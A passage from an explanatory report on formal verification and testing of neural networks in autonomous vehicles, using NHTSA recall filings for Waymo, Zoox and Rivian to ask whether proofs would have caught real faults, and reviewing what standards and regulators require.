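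The other tools did influence development. In the tunnel project, noise reduced the network's confidence by 95% on average, so the developers added noisy pictures to the training data and trained new models. One model performed better with snow and haze, and another with electronic noise from the camera. They chose the second because weather affects only the cameras near the tunnel's ends. In a working tunnel, the finished system did better than the one it was meant to replace. But the older system used conventional image processing, so this comparison does not show how much the kit contributed.

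For the retinal network, coverage of neuron combinations fell late in training, which suggested it had more neurons than it needed. The developers pruned it by 74%, which more than halved the prediction time. Sahu and colleagues describe the accuracy as similar, with a "reduction by 0.1", but do not say whether this means 0.1 or 10 percentage points. Random specks reduced the network's confidence by about 80% on pictures of healthy eyes but only 5% on diseased ones. The developers suspected that the network responded to the specks as it would to small lesions.

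The runtime monitor flagged a few retinal images whose neuron patterns did not occur in the training data. The network was at least 92% confident about each one, so its confidence did not indicate that they were unfamiliar. Ubotica also used the stored patterns to show doctors similar training images alongside each result.

These projects show that the kit's measurements can help developers improve a network. Neither company used the kit's verifier, so the projects are not evidence for or against it.

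### Retraining on counterexamples

In principle, engineers can use counterexamples as training data. They train a network, search for an input on which it breaks the requirement, label that input correctly, add it and similar inputs to the training data, and train again. They repeat this until the search finds no counterexample or a verifier proves the requirement. If the search had found the missed bend from the opening example, they would have filmed or simulated more bends of that radius.

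Fremont and colleagues report doing one round of this with TaxiNet, the aircraft-taxiing system described earlier. Using VerifAI, they found that it performed badly at certain times of day, so they generated a new training set that covered the day better. The retrained system no longer failed at those times and performed better overall. More data cannot explain the improvement, because the new set was the same size as the original.

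Even so, this result did not require a proof. VerifAI found the failures by simulation, and the remedy was training data that covered more times of day. If engineers had listed time of day as a condition, a simple check of the training data, like the kit's coverage tool, might have revealed the same gap. In the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, it was also more varied training data, not the verifier, that kept the highway network in its lane.

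A real counterexample from a verifier is also harder to use than one from a simulator. A simulator produces a complete scene with known positions, so engineers have the label immediately. A counterexample found in the late layers may not match any picture, as with Audi's network. One found by making small changes to pixels is easy to label, but engineers learn little from it about how the network will behave on new roads.

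### Training a network so that a proof succeeds

Certified training makes the property part of the training. Ordinary training penalises a network's error on each example. Certified training also computes an upper bound on the network's error for any input near the example, and penalises that bound. CORA, one of the verifiers in the 2025 competition, can train robust networks this way. It can also verify networks that control a system over time, such as a car keeping its distance.

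However, accuracy often falls, partly because the requirement itself can conflict with the labels. Suppose two training pictures show a straight road and a slight bend, and no pixel differs between them by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network must give the same answer for all changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the picture halfway between them must count as both straight and a bend. No network can meet this requirement and also classify both pictures correctly. Accuracy also falls because the bound is usually an over-approximation, so training penalises errors that the network would never make. This can force the network to react less to real differences.

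The loss of accuracy can be large. The image classifiers described earlier were only about 57% accurate on unaltered pictures when they had to withstand the larger changes. Training can also improve a network's behaviour without making it provable, as Bukhari and colleagues found with their track-finding network.

### Faults that reached the road

Manufacturers in the United States report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filings. These reports give a rough idea of whether known methods of proof would have exposed the faults that occur in practice. They do not record whether a neural network was responsible, so classifying the faults involves some guesswork. The form has a field for the cause, but manufacturers often leave it blank, as Waymo did in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which concerns flooded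 roads. Manufacturers sometimes give the cause in the description of the defect instead.

In September 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or slowed for the bus but then drove on too early. Waymo had designed them to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After a software release on 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions, the cars sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

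This looks like a design fault in the specification, because the aim of not blocking the bus could override the duty to wait for it. The requirement is easy to write in terms of signals inside the car:

always (if the car has stopped for a school bus whose lights are flashing or whose stop arm is out, then its speed stays at 0)

Suppose the part of the software that decides whether to drive receives three yes-or-no signals: lights flashing, stop arm out, and car blocking the bus. A verifier would check all eight combinations and find that the car drives off when the signals for flashing lights and blocking the bus are both "yes". It would find this no matter how rarely the third signal was "yes". Engineers might therefore have found the fault before the August release, since Waymo states that the feature was already present but did not yet cause this behaviour. The real software is certainly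 more complicated, but a proof would have had a good chance of exposing this fault.

The requirement does not help if the car fails to recognise the bus or its lights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating further incidents with school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, which happened after Waymo had updated all the affected cars. It has not determined the probable cause, so these incidents may not have been recognition failures.

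On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributes the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction". At more than 40 mph, its vehicles could wrongly predict that a car edging out of a driveway would continue into their lane. They planned their path around this prediction and could not react in time if the car stopped instead. If a trained network made the prediction, this is a typical design fault.

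Engineers could require the robotaxi to keep a safe path available whether the other car stays or pulls out. The inputs are positions and speeds, so this requirement is no harder to write than those for the motorway predictor of 2017. But it must limit what the other driver may do. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier lorry example, a car travelling at 40 mph takes about 36 m to stop. If another car may pull out 20 m ahead at any moment, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, and the verifier will always find a counterexample. The result therefore depends on which behaviour engineers consider reasonable.

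Within two days of the collision, Zoox used simulation and analysis to establish that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and by 17 April it had updated every car on public roads. Its engineers did not need a proof to find the problem once they knew which scene to examine. The difficulty was presumably thinking of that scene beforehand, and a verifier could have helped only if the engineers had described a range of situations that included it.

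A month later in San Francisco, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move but did not touch the rider. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), when the car was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s, it could lose track of a person lying close to it. This could be a design fault in a detection network or a software fault in the code that tracks objects over time.

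In either case, engineers could require a car that has detected a person beside it to stay still until it has seen that person leave. This requirement concerns the car's record of detections, so engineers would not need to define a person in pixels. Checking the tracking software against it, on the assumption that detections can disappear at any time, would probably have exposed the fault. The requirement would not help with a person the car had never detected.

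**Motorway construction zones.** In April and May 2026, Waymo's robotaxis drove into closed sections of freeway in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In one day, seven of them drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible reasons: the cars put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Both reasons fit the definition of a design fault. As with the school buses, the priority would be easy to express as a property, but recognising a construction zone from its signs and cones is as hard to specify as recognising a pedestrian.

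Besides improving recognition, Waymo made its cars slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone, and it now uses information about planned closures and more help from remote staff. These measures resemble the approach of making the vehicle tolerate a network's errors. The problem may not be over, since *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports two further recalls in November, one of them over closed freeway lanes.

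A similar recognition problem occurred in June 2026, when a Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the remedy as improving an existing ability to detect smoke. Zoox had therefore evidently thought of smoke beforehand, but listing a condition is not enough if nobody can specify how it appears in sensor data.

Some recalls have several causes. Zoox counted 62 cases in which its cars crossed a lane line unnecessarily near an intersection. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the company attributes them to causes including mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. Mislabelling suggests a design fault, but an unexpected change of route could be an ordinary software fault.

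### Driver-assistance recalls

Rivian recalled 24,214 cars because their hands-free highway system, a driver-assistance system that requires a human driver to stay attentive, might not correctly identify the vehicle ahead (NHTSA, 2025). The adaptive-cruise-control network in the kit's examples has a similar task, and the verifier can prove that the network never picks an empty slot. That property would not have exposed the Rivian fault, since a network can satisfy it by never picking any vehicle.

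Engineers could add a requirement that the network pick the nearest vehicle in the car's own lane. But Claims Journal (2025) reports that the system had misclassified a slow vehicle in the incident that led to the recall. If such an error happens before the selection step, the vehicle may be missing from the verified network's inputs.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V165* describes a camera module that can become overloaded when it tracks many moving objects in dense traffic. The module may then reset, which can switch off the rear-view picture, collision warnings and lane-keeping. This is best classed as a software fault, although a faster processor might also prevent it. A proof about a network's outputs does not show that the computer can produce them in time. It would be more suitable to analyse the longest possible computing time, as engineers already do for conventional software.

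These cases are too few to estimate what share of faults a proof could prevent, and any missing requirement looks obvious in hindsight. Recalls also leave out faults that developers found and corrected before release, by proof or by testing. Still, the faults that look easiest to expose formally involve rules about priority and memory, which operate on information the car has already extracted from its sensors. Faults in recognising smoke and construction zones are harder to expose this way, and they are also where engineers most need evidence of generalisation.

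### What standards and regulators ask for

UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, largely leaves the choice of methods to the developer, as ISO/PAS 8800 does. A manufacturer can therefore include a formal proof in its safety case, but it can also argue from tests, simulation and monitoring. Fremont and colleagues list ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 among the standards that need better tools for checking compliance. They expect formal methods to help with this in future, but developers are not currently obliged to use them.

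Cheng and colleagues had similar hopes for nn-dependability-kit, and said they were working to bring their safety concept to standards committees. In aviation, the European regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied the use of formal methods in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance). The project used a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical part will last as its case study. Correct behaviour is easier to specify for this task than for road perception, because the inputs are measurements and engineers know, for example, that more wear should not lengthen the estimate. ForMuLA was a research project, and it did not make formal proof a condition for approving aircraft.

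NHTSA's recall form has fields for the defect, its cause, the sequence of events and the remedy, but none for evidence that the remedy works. In the six complete filings on automated driving, Waymo and Zoox mention validation, simulation and vehicle tests, but never a formal proof. Their engineers may have used formal methods without reporting it, but the form did not require them to use such methods or to report using them.

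The school-bus recall is a case where such evidence could help a regulator. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating continued violations after the update. More driving without a violation would give only statistical evidence that the update works. A proof could establish that the car always waits when its software registers a stopped bus with flashing lights, and investigators could then focus on whether the car recognises the bus.
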